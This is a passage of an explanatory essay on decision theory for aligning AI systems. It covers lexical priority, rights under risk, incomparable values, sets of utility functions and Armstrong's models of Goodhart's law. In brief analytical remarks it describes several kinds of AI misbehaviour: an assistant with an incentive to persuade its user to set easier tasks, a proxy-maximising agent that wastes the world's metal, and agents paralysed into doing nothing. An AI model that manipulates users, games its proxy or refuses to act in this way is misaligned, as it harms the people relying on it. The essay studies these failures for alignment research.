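The penalty's shape near the minimum also matters. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compares several curves for combining an AI system's task with limits on the harm it does. One subtracts the square of any violation from a linear reward for the task. Since the square is flat at zero, a small violation is barely penalised, and the agent always commits one if that increases its task reward. If each unit of violation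 brings 10 units of reward, the agent violates the limit by 5 units. A straight-line penalty of more than 10 per unit would prevent any violation, but with a penalty of less than 10 the agent would violate the limit as much as it could.

Another of their curves is ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses, where x is negative. A loss of 1 lowers utility by 1.7, and offsetting it takes a gain of 4.6 in another variable. Offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of 594, and a loss of 5 takes about 10⁶⁴. The curve allows small exchanges but behaves almost like a hard constraint for large losses. Smith and colleagues prefer smooth curves to fixed thresholds partly because designers may not be able to specify a threshold in advance, and partly because a value may gradually lose priority as it improves. The second reason doesn't apply well to a licence or a course of antibiotics.

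### Worth nothing below a threshold

Equalising marginal values can lead to the worst possible outcome when a variable is worth nothing below a threshold. Suppose a forest and a wetland share a budget of 100 units. Each collapses and is worth nothing if it receives less than 60 units; otherwise, it is worth the square root of its funding. An even split gives each 50, so both collapse and utility is zero, even though marginal values are equal because one more unit would add nothing to either. Giving all 100 units to the forest yields a utility of 10.

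The value of a larger budget is just as irregular. Raising the budget from 118 to 119 adds 0.05 to the highest possible utility, but raising it from 119 to 120 adds 4.6 because both can then survive. An agent with a budget of 119 that judged the value of the next unit by the last one would badly underestimate it.

To find the best plan, the agent has to consider each possible selection of variables to bring above their thresholds, apply the rule of equal marginal value within it, and compare the results. The number of selections doubles with each added variable, so twenty variables allow more than a million. Triage relies on this calculation, which is still needed when returns diminish above the threshold.

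### Why no single number can represent absolute priority

In a *lexical ordering*, one value has absolute priority over another, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. If health has lexical priority over friendship, the outcome with more health is better, however small the difference, and friendship matters only when health is exactly equal.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent such an ordering if both variables are continuous. Suppose health and friendship can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some function U represents the ordering.

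1. At every level of health h, full friendship is better than none, so U(h, 1) is greater than U(h, 0). The interval between these two numbers contains at least one fraction, a ratio of whole numbers.
2. Any higher level of health is better even with no friendship, so its interval lies entirely above the interval for h. Intervals for different levels never overlap, and each therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains.
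3. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. A mathematician can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, but cannot do this with the real numbers. So there are not enough fractions for every level of health to have its own, and U cannot exist.

The proof depends on health being continuous. If health h came only in whole units, the function h + f/(1 + f) would represent the ordering for any friendship f ≥ 0, because the second term never reaches 1. A large weight on health can also represent the ordering when measurements have limited precision. If an agent records health to the nearest 0.01 and friendship runs from 0 to 100, any weight on health above 10,000 reproduces the lexical ordering exactly.

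The ordering may still be a poor guide. When health is continuous, two options almost never tie on it, so friendship almost never affects a decision. The woman would spend all 100 hours on health as long as each hour improved it even slightly. A ceiling on health solves this, because if health is full at 40 hours, she has 60 left for everything else. Smith and colleagues describe a method of this kind from earlier work, in which an AI system first brings its safety objective up to a threshold and only then maximises performance.

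Pihlakas suggests combining the two approaches, for example by placing a set of alignment goals above a set of performance goals and using curved functions within each set. In his post on homeostasis, he adds that the higher set should include everything for which an extreme loss would be unacceptable, because the agent would accept any loss in a lower goal for the smallest gain in a higher one.

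### Absolute priority under risk

A large weight no longer works like absolute priority once outcomes are uncertain. With a weight of 10,001 on health, a one-in-a-million chance of an extra unit of health adds about 0.01 to expected utility, so the agent would give up that chance for one certain unit of friendship.

Expected utility theory requires *continuity*. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. For example, a healthy day is better than a day with a headache, which is better than death. Continuity then implies that some risk of death, perhaps a minute one, is worth taking to avoid the headache. Someone who gives life lexical priority over headaches, and extends that priority to every risk of death, denies this.

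In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith examines ways to express that priority in numbers. He shows that giving death an infinite disutility does not work, using the example of a doctor who has to choose between three medicines. All three cure a fatal disease, but their risks of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should clearly choose the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three have an expected utility of minus infinity and the theory treats them as equally good.

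Diminishing returns can imitate an absolute priority more closely. Suppose one headache has a utility of −1, two together −1½, three −1¾ and so on, never going below −2. If death scores −2 or less, no number of headaches is worse than a certain death, and every utility is finite. With death at exactly −2, however, the agent would accept almost a 50% risk of death to prevent one headache. It is more sensible to set death at −2 million, so that the agent accepts a risk of up to one in two million to prevent one headache, and never more than one in a million, however many headaches it could prevent.

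This approach gives absolutists much of what they want, because it sometimes allows small risks but never large ones, whatever the benefit. Martin Smith objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently. In his example, the tenth person's headache counts for 1/512 as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

He also considers keeping separate numbers for separate kinds of value. Lee-Stronach (2018) had developed this idea in *Moral priorities under risk* to defend lexical priority. With this method, the doctor compares the risks of death first and looks at headaches only to break a tie. She now ranks the three medicines correctly, but even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would still outweigh any number of headaches.

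### If a right outranks every benefit

Rights raise the same difficulty. Suppose a rule against punishing the innocent outranks every benefit, but no court is completely certain that a defendant is guilty. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that anyone who accepts such a rule has three ways of dealing with risk, all unattractive.

A court with zero tolerance for convicting the innocent would convict nobody, because there is always some chance that a defendant is innocent. Similarly, almost every act has some tiny chance of breaking almost any rule. Someone who thought that keeping promises outranked every benefit could do nothing, because any act might break a promise she had forgotten. If such a rule had absolute force only when a violation was certain, it would have almost no effect, because violations are almost never certain.

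The remaining option is to give the rule absolute force only above some threshold of risk, such as 1%. Suppose two acts each carry an independent risk of 0.9% and bring large benefits. Each is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer thinks it implausible that two acts could each be right regardless of the other and yet be wrong together.

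He finds the opposite problem when a good, rather than a prohibition, has absolute priority. A donor with $20,000 believes that producing an artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief, provided the chance of success is above the threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the threshold chance. If the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so if the donor considers the gifts together, both artists should get the money.

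A designer could avoid both problems by applying the threshold to the agent's whole plan. Total risk then becomes another budget, and whether one act is permissible depends on how much of that budget the other uses up. But this makes the right way to treat one person depend on how many other people the agent deals with. If a court allowed itself a 1% chance of ever convicting an innocent person in 1,000 trials, it would need to be about 99.999% certain of guilt in each. A court with ten trials would need only 99.9%.

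### Rights as limits on acts

Defenders of absolute rights can reply that a right limits what an agent may do, rather than giving it a quantity to minimise. Robert Nozick called such limits *side constraints*. An agent that minimised the number of lies in the world would tell one lie to prevent five. An agent under a side constraint against lying would not, because it rules out every plan in which it lies before comparing the rest.

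This reply is strongest when the constraint covers only intentional acts. According to the doctrine of double effect, intentionally harming an innocent person may be forbidden even when causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect is not. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he does not intend to kill them. Most everyday acts, such as making toast, then carry no risk of breaking the rule, because people do them without intending harm, even if they could accidentally burn down a neighbour's house.

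Huemer replies that people may have intentions they are unaware of, although he accepts that a rule about conscious intentions could avoid this problem. His more serious objection is that the agent may be unsure who is innocent. If one may harm an attacker but never an innocent person, someone who intends to harm a suspected attacker still needs to know how much doubt is acceptable. A judge who intends to punish a defendant faces the same question.

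Side constraints that also forbid imposing risks bring back the problem of doing nothing. As a project description from Stockholm University explains, most actions carry some risk of harming another person, so if a right against risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself, people have a duty to abstain from most actions. Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a threshold for risk, but this brings back the problem raised by Huemer's two acts. Smith and colleagues expect a similar paralysis in AI systems with dozens of strictly protected objectives, since almost every action would harm at least one of them and the systems would usually choose to do nothing.

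In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) counts the rights of people who impose risks as well as the rights of those exposed to them. A ban on imposing any risk would stop people from cooking, driving or building, and so take away much of what rights protect. This explains why zero tolerance of risk is wrong, but it also means that the right against risk has to be weighed against other rights, which an absolutist wanted to avoid.

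Decision theorists sometimes ignore *de minimis* risks, those too small to matter. If the cutoff is a probability, an agent can divide any large risk into many small ones and ignore each. Martin Smith's own answer is to set the cutoff by how abnormal an outcome would be, and to use probability for the rest of the calculation. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* applies this approach to someone whose toast-making could, very improbably, start a fire that kills a neighbour. Such a fire would require several things to go wrong in ways that call for an explanation. An outcome that could come about in many abnormal ways is still abnormal, so risks of this kind do not add up to one that the agent has to count.

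The approach has a drawback in cases that resemble a lottery. If a machine draws one of a billion numbered balls and kills someone when a particular ball comes up, no draw is more abnormal than any other. An absolute rule would therefore forbid using the machine, whatever the benefit, while allowing people to make toast even if a fatal fire were more likely.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a problem for value functions meant to permit small risks of violating a duty and forbid large ones. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, a large enough benefit should outweigh a large risk, and it always will if benefits are unlimited and the disutility of a violation is finite. A ceiling on the total benefit prevents this, as it did with the headaches, but only by giving some people's pain less weight than the same pain in others.

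## Values that cannot be compared

Someone who gives life absolute priority over headaches can still rank any two outcomes, but other choices seem to leave people without a ranking. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his mother. Even with good estimates of how much he could contribute and how much she would suffer, he found neither option better.

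A utility function does not allow for outcomes that cannot be compared, because it assumes *completeness*, meaning that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if he was right, no utility function can represent human values completely. But people can often rank outcomes without a common measure, as when they weigh a building's appearance against its cost. There is also an argument that anyone with limited resources has to rank all outcomes.

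### The argument from scarcity

The argument has three premises:

1. Resources are scarce, so an agent has to give up some of one value to get more of another.
2. If the agent's choices are consistent, they reveal the rate at which it exchanges the two.
3. If its choices are inconsistent, it wastes resources.

Suppose a city pays for 300 free concerts in the spring instead of saving one life. In the autumn it cancels 500 concerts to save one life. If it had refused both exchanges, the same number of people would have lived and it would have held 200 more concerts. A city that valued a life at 400 concerts, or at any other fixed number, could not make this mistake. So it seems that an agent that wastes nothing must have an exchange rate between any two values, even if it never states one.

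Scarcity forces choices, but a choice doesn't require a full ranking. The city has to adopt one budget, so it only needs to find one that no other budget is better than, and it can leave thousands of pairs unranked. People also pick things without thinking them better than the alternatives. In another of Wang's examples, someone choosing a holiday weighs Gaudí's architecture in Barcelona against lower prices in Lisbon.

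If she books Lisbon, an observer can't tell whether she preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after further thought. Economists who infer a utility function from what shoppers buy assume completeness, so the function they infer is not evidence of completeness. The same problem affects the data used to align AI systems with human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply these data generally have to choose one of two alternatives and cannot call them incomparable.

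### Two careers

The best-known argument against completeness is the *small-improvement argument*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out using an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say with £1,000 a year more, would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be. So the original careers are not equally good, and none of the three relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

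No utility function can reproduce this pattern. A utility function gives law and music a number each, and if neither number is higher, the two are equal, so any improvement to law makes law better. Suppose law scores 90 for income and 40 for artistic fulfilment, while music scores 30 and 80. With straight lines and weights of 0.4 on income and 0.6 on fulfilment, both careers total 60, and one more point of income makes law better. Changing the weights or the curves only moves the tie. With weights of 0.35 and 0.65, it occurs when law scores about 104 for income. With the original weights and square-root curves, it occurs at about 88. There is never more than one income for law at which neither career is better, whereas Raz's example needs a range of incomes.

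Many methods for learning people's preferences allow for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility),

where a higher β means fewer errors. This can explain why someone picks law over music half the time, but not why a pay rise makes so little difference. If she picks better-paid law over ordinary law 99 times in 100, the model predicts that she will also pick it over music 99 times in 100. If she still picks it only about half the time, the model is wrong. That doesn't prove that her preferences are incomplete, because a model in which people make more errors when comparing very different things could also fit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do cite experiments that they take to show that some people's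 preferences really are incomplete.

### Whether gaps waste resources

A person with such a gap looks easy to exploit. Suppose she is offered the better-paid legal job. She agrees to swap it for the musical career, since neither is better, and then swaps the musical career for the ordinary legal job for the same reason. She has lost £1,000 a year and gained nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a case of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

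According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid legal job, she refuses the ordinary one. This rule makes her choices depend on her history, since someone who had started with the musical career could accept the same legal job without breaking it. Gustafsson rejects this dependence, but it seems a minor drawback for a person who really has no ranking of the two careers.

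The city can avoid waste in a similar way. If it thinks a life is worth more than 250 concerts and less than 600, but has no view in between, it can adopt any rate in that range and keep to it. Any of these rates would avoid waste, so the need to avoid waste can't show that the city already had one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill the gaps without contradiction. The argument from scarcity therefore shows that the city should make its budget decisions together, or at least consistently, but not that its residents already have an exchange rate for a designer to discover.

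### Parity

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that neither of Raz's careers is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks people can still compare them. She calls such options *on a par* and considers this a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she explains that options on a par are typically qualitatively very different, with each better in some respects, but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

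Chang's argument for comparability starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The same kind of reasoning could "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

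In February 2025 Chang applied her account to AI at an Oxford colloquium. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang found two mistakes about human values in the way developers design AI. First, developers use proxies that contain no judgement of value, as when a hiring program looks for CVs like those of existing staff. Second, they assume that if two options are not equal, one must be better. Chang proposed small systems, each built for one kind of evaluative problem, that work directly with facts about value and turn to people when options are on a par.

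Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this would work in recruitment. When the system cannot rank two candidates, it flags the choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in this case, and this decision also changes how the algorithm treats later candidates. The project was to last one year and use simplified models, so it could at most show that such a system is possible, not that it would make large AI systems safer.

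Chang holds that people settle hard choices by committing to an option or drifting into one. A woman who could marry Tom, Dick or Harry can commit to Harry, which makes him the best partner for her, or drift into life with him, which leaves him on a par with the others. A machine might predict her commitment, but Chang thinks a prediction can't replace it, because Harry becomes the best partner only once she commits to him. This claim about commitment is the most contestable part of the proposal, but the practical part doesn't depend on it. Whatever a committee thinks about commitment, it would want to know if it can't rank two candidates.

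Speed is a bigger obstacle. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and pointless. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang accepts that the change would be expensive but calls it necessary for alignment.

### Ignorance or vagueness

Some philosophers explain Raz's example without claiming that the careers can't be compared. One possible explanation is that the person doesn't know which career is better. Her uncertainty about how they would turn out is much larger than the value of an extra £1,000 a year, so a rise that small leaves her as unsure as before. Wang replies that Sartre's student would still find his choice hard if he could predict the consequences exactly. But the student might still not know how much each consequence matters, so this reply won't convince someone who thinks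 there is a correct answer.

The other explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music. On Raz's view it is false that law is better, whereas on this view it is neither true nor false. Espinoza contends in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot show which view is right. John Broome went further and argued that if comparisons of value are vague, there is no incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples to a principle he relied on have weakened his case.

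Chang answers that the right response differs. In her chapter, she says that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, people may always flip a coin when they face uncertainty or vagueness, but never when they face a hard choice. This test doesn't seem reliable. A doctor unsure which of two drugs would save a patient would be wrong to flip a coin if she could look it up. In the interview, Chang treats a choice between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream as a case of parity, yet flipping a coin there seems harmless. Wang, who also thinks that some options are incommensurable, finds an arbitrary pick between Lisbon and Barcelona entirely appropriate. People's reluctance to flip a coin seems to depend more on the stakes than on whether the options are on a par.

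A designer can decide how a system should represent such choices without settling this dispute, which matters more for what the system should do next. If the problem is ignorance, the system should look for more information, but that won't help if the person already knows everything relevant.

### A set of utility functions

To represent a gap, a designer can replace the single utility function with a set of them. One option then counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees:

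x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) uses this definition. It cites the economist Robert Aumann, who studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962 and found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

Suppose that any weight on income from 0.3 to 0.5 is acceptable in the choice between law and music, with the rest of the weight on fulfilment. Music wins by 65 to 55 at 0.3, and law wins by 65 to 55 at 0.5, so neither is better. If law's income score rises from 90 to 95, music still wins at 0.3 and law at 0.5. Law wins at every acceptable weight only if its income score rises above 123, and music does so only if law's income score falls below 70. A set of utility functions, one for each weight, can therefore reproduce the small-improvement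 pattern, which a single function cannot.

The set of functions also works with a budget. Suppose the woman with 100 hours and square-root curves has no settled view on whether health or friendship matters more, and finds weights of 3, 2 and 1 for health, friendship and knowledge as acceptable as 2, 3 and 1. The first weights give health 64 hours and friendship 29, and the second weights swap those amounts. Neither split scores higher than the other on both functions, but each scores higher on both than an equal division among the three values, so the set rules out equal division. Averaging the two functions would give her a single function with a single exchange rate again.

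Wang suggests building an AI agent with several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. The agent acts when the models agree and treats the choice as hard when they disagree. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single model. The Pareto frontier can't replace the set of models, because it contains every option that is best in some respect, however trivial. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the frontier, whereas models with only slightly different weights would all favour preventing the Holocaust.

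The designer still has to choose the range, and limits of 0.3 and 0.5 may be as arbitrary as a single weight of 0.4. They also create a sharp boundary at an income score of 123, whereas Raz's example suggests a blurred one. But an error in the limits affects only choices near the edge of the gap, and if the range is too wide, the agent asks for help more often than necessary.

A set of functions can also give odd results for gambles. Suppose one function scores law 10, music 0 and teaching 4, while another scores law 0, music 10 and teaching 4. Neither law nor music is better than teaching, because the functions disagree. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the toss is better than teaching even though neither of its possible outcomes is. This violates the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible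 outcomes is better than one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines this principle.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley proposes leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked where ethical principles conflict. Three principles may rank outcomes in a circle, like the preferences among three flats, with B above A, C above B and A above C. Leaving only A and C unranked doesn't work, because ranking C above B and B above A implies that C is above A. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must stay open. He suggests that an agent facing an unranked pair could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

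### Outrage at a price

Some comparisons provoke anger instead of indecision. In *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock argued that people apply different rules to different relationships. Families share, armies follow rank, and markets set prices. A trade-off seems taboo when someone puts a price on something that people think belongs under another rule, such as a child's life.

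Tetlock and colleagues (2000) tested reactions to such trade-offs in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others read about an administrator who had to choose which of two sick boys to save. The researchers also varied what he chose, and whether he found the decision easy and decided quickly or found it hard and took a long time. Participants thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him for taking a long time to choose between a boy and money, even if he finally paid for the transplant.

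This is poor evidence that people cannot compare a life with money. If participants had thought neither option better, they should have expected the administrator to find the decision hard, as they did when he had to choose between two boys. Instead they seemed to think the answer was obvious and he should not have needed to consider it. They could have given the child's life lexical priority over money, or they could have had a very high exchange rate and a rule against discussing it.

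People do have rates for small risks, at least. Eckersley notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency values lives by what people would pay to avoid similar risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay £3 million to prevent one expected death. An official who announced that a life was worth £3 million might still cause outrage, even though people's own choices imply that rate. But the rate doesn't commit any of the 100,000 to accepting £3 million in exchange for certain death, and the experiment cannot show whether they have any rate for saving a particular child.

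A designer who asks people to price a life and records each refusal as a gap in their preferences may be recording a taboo instead. A small-improvement test would be more informative. For example, people might be unable to choose between two hospital plans. If they still can't choose when one plan would save a few more lives, their preferences may well have a gap. If one extra life is enough to decide it, they saw the plans as nearly equal.

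### Replacing preferences with norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A person may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a richer one without political freedom, and she may have no preference. If a system chose its own rate for trading wealth against freedom, it might steer her towards one country before she had made up her mind. When she does have a preference, she has constructed it from reasons and values. A utility function records that she prefers one country but not why, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation.

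Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms that the people it affects have agreed on for its role, such as the norms of a good assistant. They also think it can be useful to leave some outcomes unranked. An assistant that maximised one total score across all its tasks would have a reason to persuade its user to set easier ones. It would lack that reason if it ranked outcomes only within a given series of tasks and had no preference between one series and another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

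Wang's best reply is that norms can conflict in the same way as preferences. A good assistant should respect its user's wishes and look after the user's health, but it is hard to do both when the user asks for help planning a seventy-hour working week. Wang adds that data on people's choices are plentiful, and that the alternatives rely more on experts and so tend to be less democratic. This doesn't justify the assumption that preferences are complete, but it shows that switching the target from preferences to norms leaves the gaps in place.

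A defender of utility functions could add that the reasons for writing down an agent's trade-offs also apply to norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they think people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a particular context, and that a local utility function can then represent their preferences. Dividing 100 free hours between health, friendship and knowledge may be such a context, even for someone who could not say which of the two countries would be better for her.

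## Not knowing which variables people value

An AI system acting for many people probably would not know exactly which things they value. It might know that they care about health and suspect that they care about a thousand other things, but be unable to tell which suspicions are right. Armstrong published models of this kind of ignorance in 2018, 2019 and 2021. In all of them, the agent still maximises expected utility by averaging over the possibilities for what people value.

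### A thousand candidates

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, the agent can spend a budget of 1,000 on 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which, so each of the 1,000 has a one in ten chance of mattering. The calculations below assume that spending b on a variable raises it from zero to √b, which fits Armstrong's figure of about 14 for an investment of 200.

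If the agent maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the candidates. This is a standard case of Goodhart's law. The average of all 105 variables that people care about is then only 0.67, because the other 100 are still at zero.

Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent maximise the average of all 105. The agent can't calculate that average, but it can calculate its expected value, in which every candidate counts for a tenth as much as a known variable:

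(1/105) × [√b₁ + … + √b₅ + 0.1 × (√b₆ + … + √b₁₀₀₅)].

With square roots, the best amount to spend on a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, so each candidate gets a hundredth of what a known variable gets, or about 0.67 compared with 67. There are so many candidates that together they take two thirds of the budget. The expected average rises to 1.17, about 1.7 times what it was, even though the agent has learned nothing new about people. The gain depends on diminishing returns. With straight lines, a unit of budget would always add ten times as much when spent on a known variable, so the candidates would still get nothing.

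Armstrong then adds that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of one important thing could ruin an otherwise good outcome. He therefore has the agent maximise the expected value of the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their average. Neglecting a single candidate would save a thousandth of the agent's budget but carry a one in ten risk of scoring zero, so the agent treats all 1,005 variables alike and raises each to just under 1.

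| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each candidate | Expected average of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected lowest of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Protecting the lowest variable costs only about a seventh of the average here, because every variable is equally easy to raise.

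### When some candidates are expensive

Armstrong next makes between 1 and 99 of the candidates "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times the investment. (The limit of 99 ensures that at least one of the 100 candidates that matter is not stiff.) An agent that maximises the expected average mostly gives up on the stiff candidates. When there are 99, it raises ordinary candidates to 0.84 and stiff ones to 0.02. About ten of the stiff candidates probably matter to people, but the expected average falls only from 1.17 to 1.13, so their neglect is hard to detect from the score.

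Armstrong's graph shows the expected utility falling from about 0.13 to 0.12. Those figures fit a sum divided by all 1,005 variables, which gives a fall from 0.122 to 0.118, rather than by 105. The divisor doesn't affect how the agent spends its budget.

His description of the agent that protects the lowest variable is harder to reproduce. He reports that it neglects the stiff variables when there are few of them, in the hope that none of them matters, and treats all variables alike once there are about 40. But if a stiff variable needs 40 times the investment to reach the same level, the agent should treat it like the others even when there are few. Raising a single stiff variable to the common level takes under 4% of the budget, which is worth spending to remove a one in ten risk. The change near 40 appears if the same investment instead raises a stiff variable to one fortieth of the level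 of an ordinary one. Under square-root returns, reaching the same level then takes 1,600 times the investment. The following figures use this second interpretation.

| Stiff variables | Chance that at least one matters | Level of other variables | Level of stiff variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 39 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 99 | over 99.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

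Armstrong calls this behaviour "much more conservative" and closer to what people would want. But with 39 stiff variables, the agent uses more than 98% of its budget on those 39, of which people probably care about four. The average of the 105 variables is then 0.13, whereas an agent that ignored fragility could have achieved an expected 1.15. Someone who thinks that losing any one value ruins everything may accept that reduction, but it seems too large for anyone who is less sure.

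One compromise is to maximise the expected sum of the logarithms of the 105 variables. An agent that did this would spend on each variable in proportion to its chance of mattering, however hard it was to raise. With 39 stiff variables, it would raise ordinary candidates to 0.98 and stiff ones to 0.02. The expected average would be 1.04, and the stiff variables would end up nearly 50 times higher than if the agent maximised the average.

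The agent doesn't need to know that exactly 100 candidates matter, since it can average over different numbers too. Armstrong was less sure what to do about a variable that people might want either high or low. Diminishing returns give part of the answer. If the agent thinks both are equally likely and value is linear, the two possibilities cancel out, and it will push the variable in either direction for the slightest gain elsewhere. With a strictly concave curve, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, so the agent has a reason to leave the variable alone. For the curve 1 − e^(−x), a shift of 1 in either direction lowers expected utility by 0.54, and a shift of 3 lowers it by about 9.

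### The robot on two squares

With linear rewards, Armstrong's 2019 robot goes left and stays there forever, although it assigns only a 50.1% probability to the left square being the correct one. Armstrong argued that this can be the correct policy, even though it looks like a bad case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose one person wants the robot to spend as many turns as possible on the left, and another wants the same for the right. They must agree on a policy for the next 100 turns before they learn which wish the robot considers more likely. If they value every turn equally, a 50% chance of all 100 turns is as good as a certain 50. Sharing the time is slightly worse, because the robot earns nothing while it crosses the square in the middle. Both should therefore agree to let the robot follow the more likely wish. The person whose wish is less likely will object only after learning the odds.

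They would choose differently if their returns diminished. If the value of turns were the square root of their number, the gamble would be worth 5 to each of them (half of √100), while 50 certain turns would be worth about 7.1 (√50).

Armstrong's very mild diminishing returns are enough to make a robot that discounts later rewards visit both squares infinitely often. After n turns on a square, the reward for the next turn there is 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, the eleventh turn on the left has an expected reward of 0.15, compared with 0.50 for the first turn on the right.

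"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the robot gave the right square only a 1% chance, it would stay on the left for more than 10⁴² turns before first crossing. Its returns on the left diminish so slowly that another turn there takes that long to become worth less than a 1% chance of a full reward.

The agreement between the two people also depends on each having the same chance of being the favoured one. Armstrong thinks this condition usually fails when an AI system learns what people want, because learning methods tend to favour simple explanations and human wants are complicated. If a method halved the starting probability for every extra feature, a true reward function with ten more features than a crude proxy would start with 1/1,024 of the proxy's probability. Averaging would then favour the proxy almost every time. Armstrong considers the absence of this complexity penalty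 the hardest to ensure of the conditions he lists for trusting such an average.

### Knowing only that the proxy fails

The robot at least knows which two rewards are possible and how likely each is. In *All I know is Goodhart*, also from 2019, Armstrong considers an agent that knows only its proxy and that maximising the proxy does harm. The true utility is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the error. If any error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average and the agent maximises V.

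The further fact breaks this symmetry. Armstrong's example is a factory that should make nails but whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent could turn much of the world's metal into useless pieces. If π₀ is some default plan and π* is the plan that maximises the proxy, the agent knows that U is lower under π* than under π₀. Rearranging gives

W(π₀) − W(π*) > V(π*) − V(π₀).

The right side is how much the proxy gains from being maximised, so the error has to get worse by more than that gain. A more powerful agent can raise the proxy further, so the same fact rules out more of the possible errors.

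Suppose the default plan scores 0 on the proxy, a moderate plan 6 and the maximal plan 10. Only the maximal plan's true value differs from its score, by −15, −5, 5 or 15 with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know about Goodhart's law expects 10 from the maximal plan and chooses it. An agent that knows the maximal plan is worse than the default can rule out every difference except −15, so it expects −5 from that plan and chooses the moderate one.

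A commenter objected that the agent would just find another plan that scored almost as high, perhaps 9.9 on the proxy in the example, and had an error of its own. Unless the agent has some reason to think the two plans' errors are related, it learns nothing about one from the failure of the other. Armstrong replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

Another commenter pointed out that this fact doesn't tell an agent when to stop. In his example, the true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together can't exceed 20. At the start, x is 2 and y is 10, so utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses spare resources and lifts utility to 30. Raising x further takes resources from y, and an agent that looks only at x sees steady progress even as utility falls to 20 when x reaches 20.

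### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

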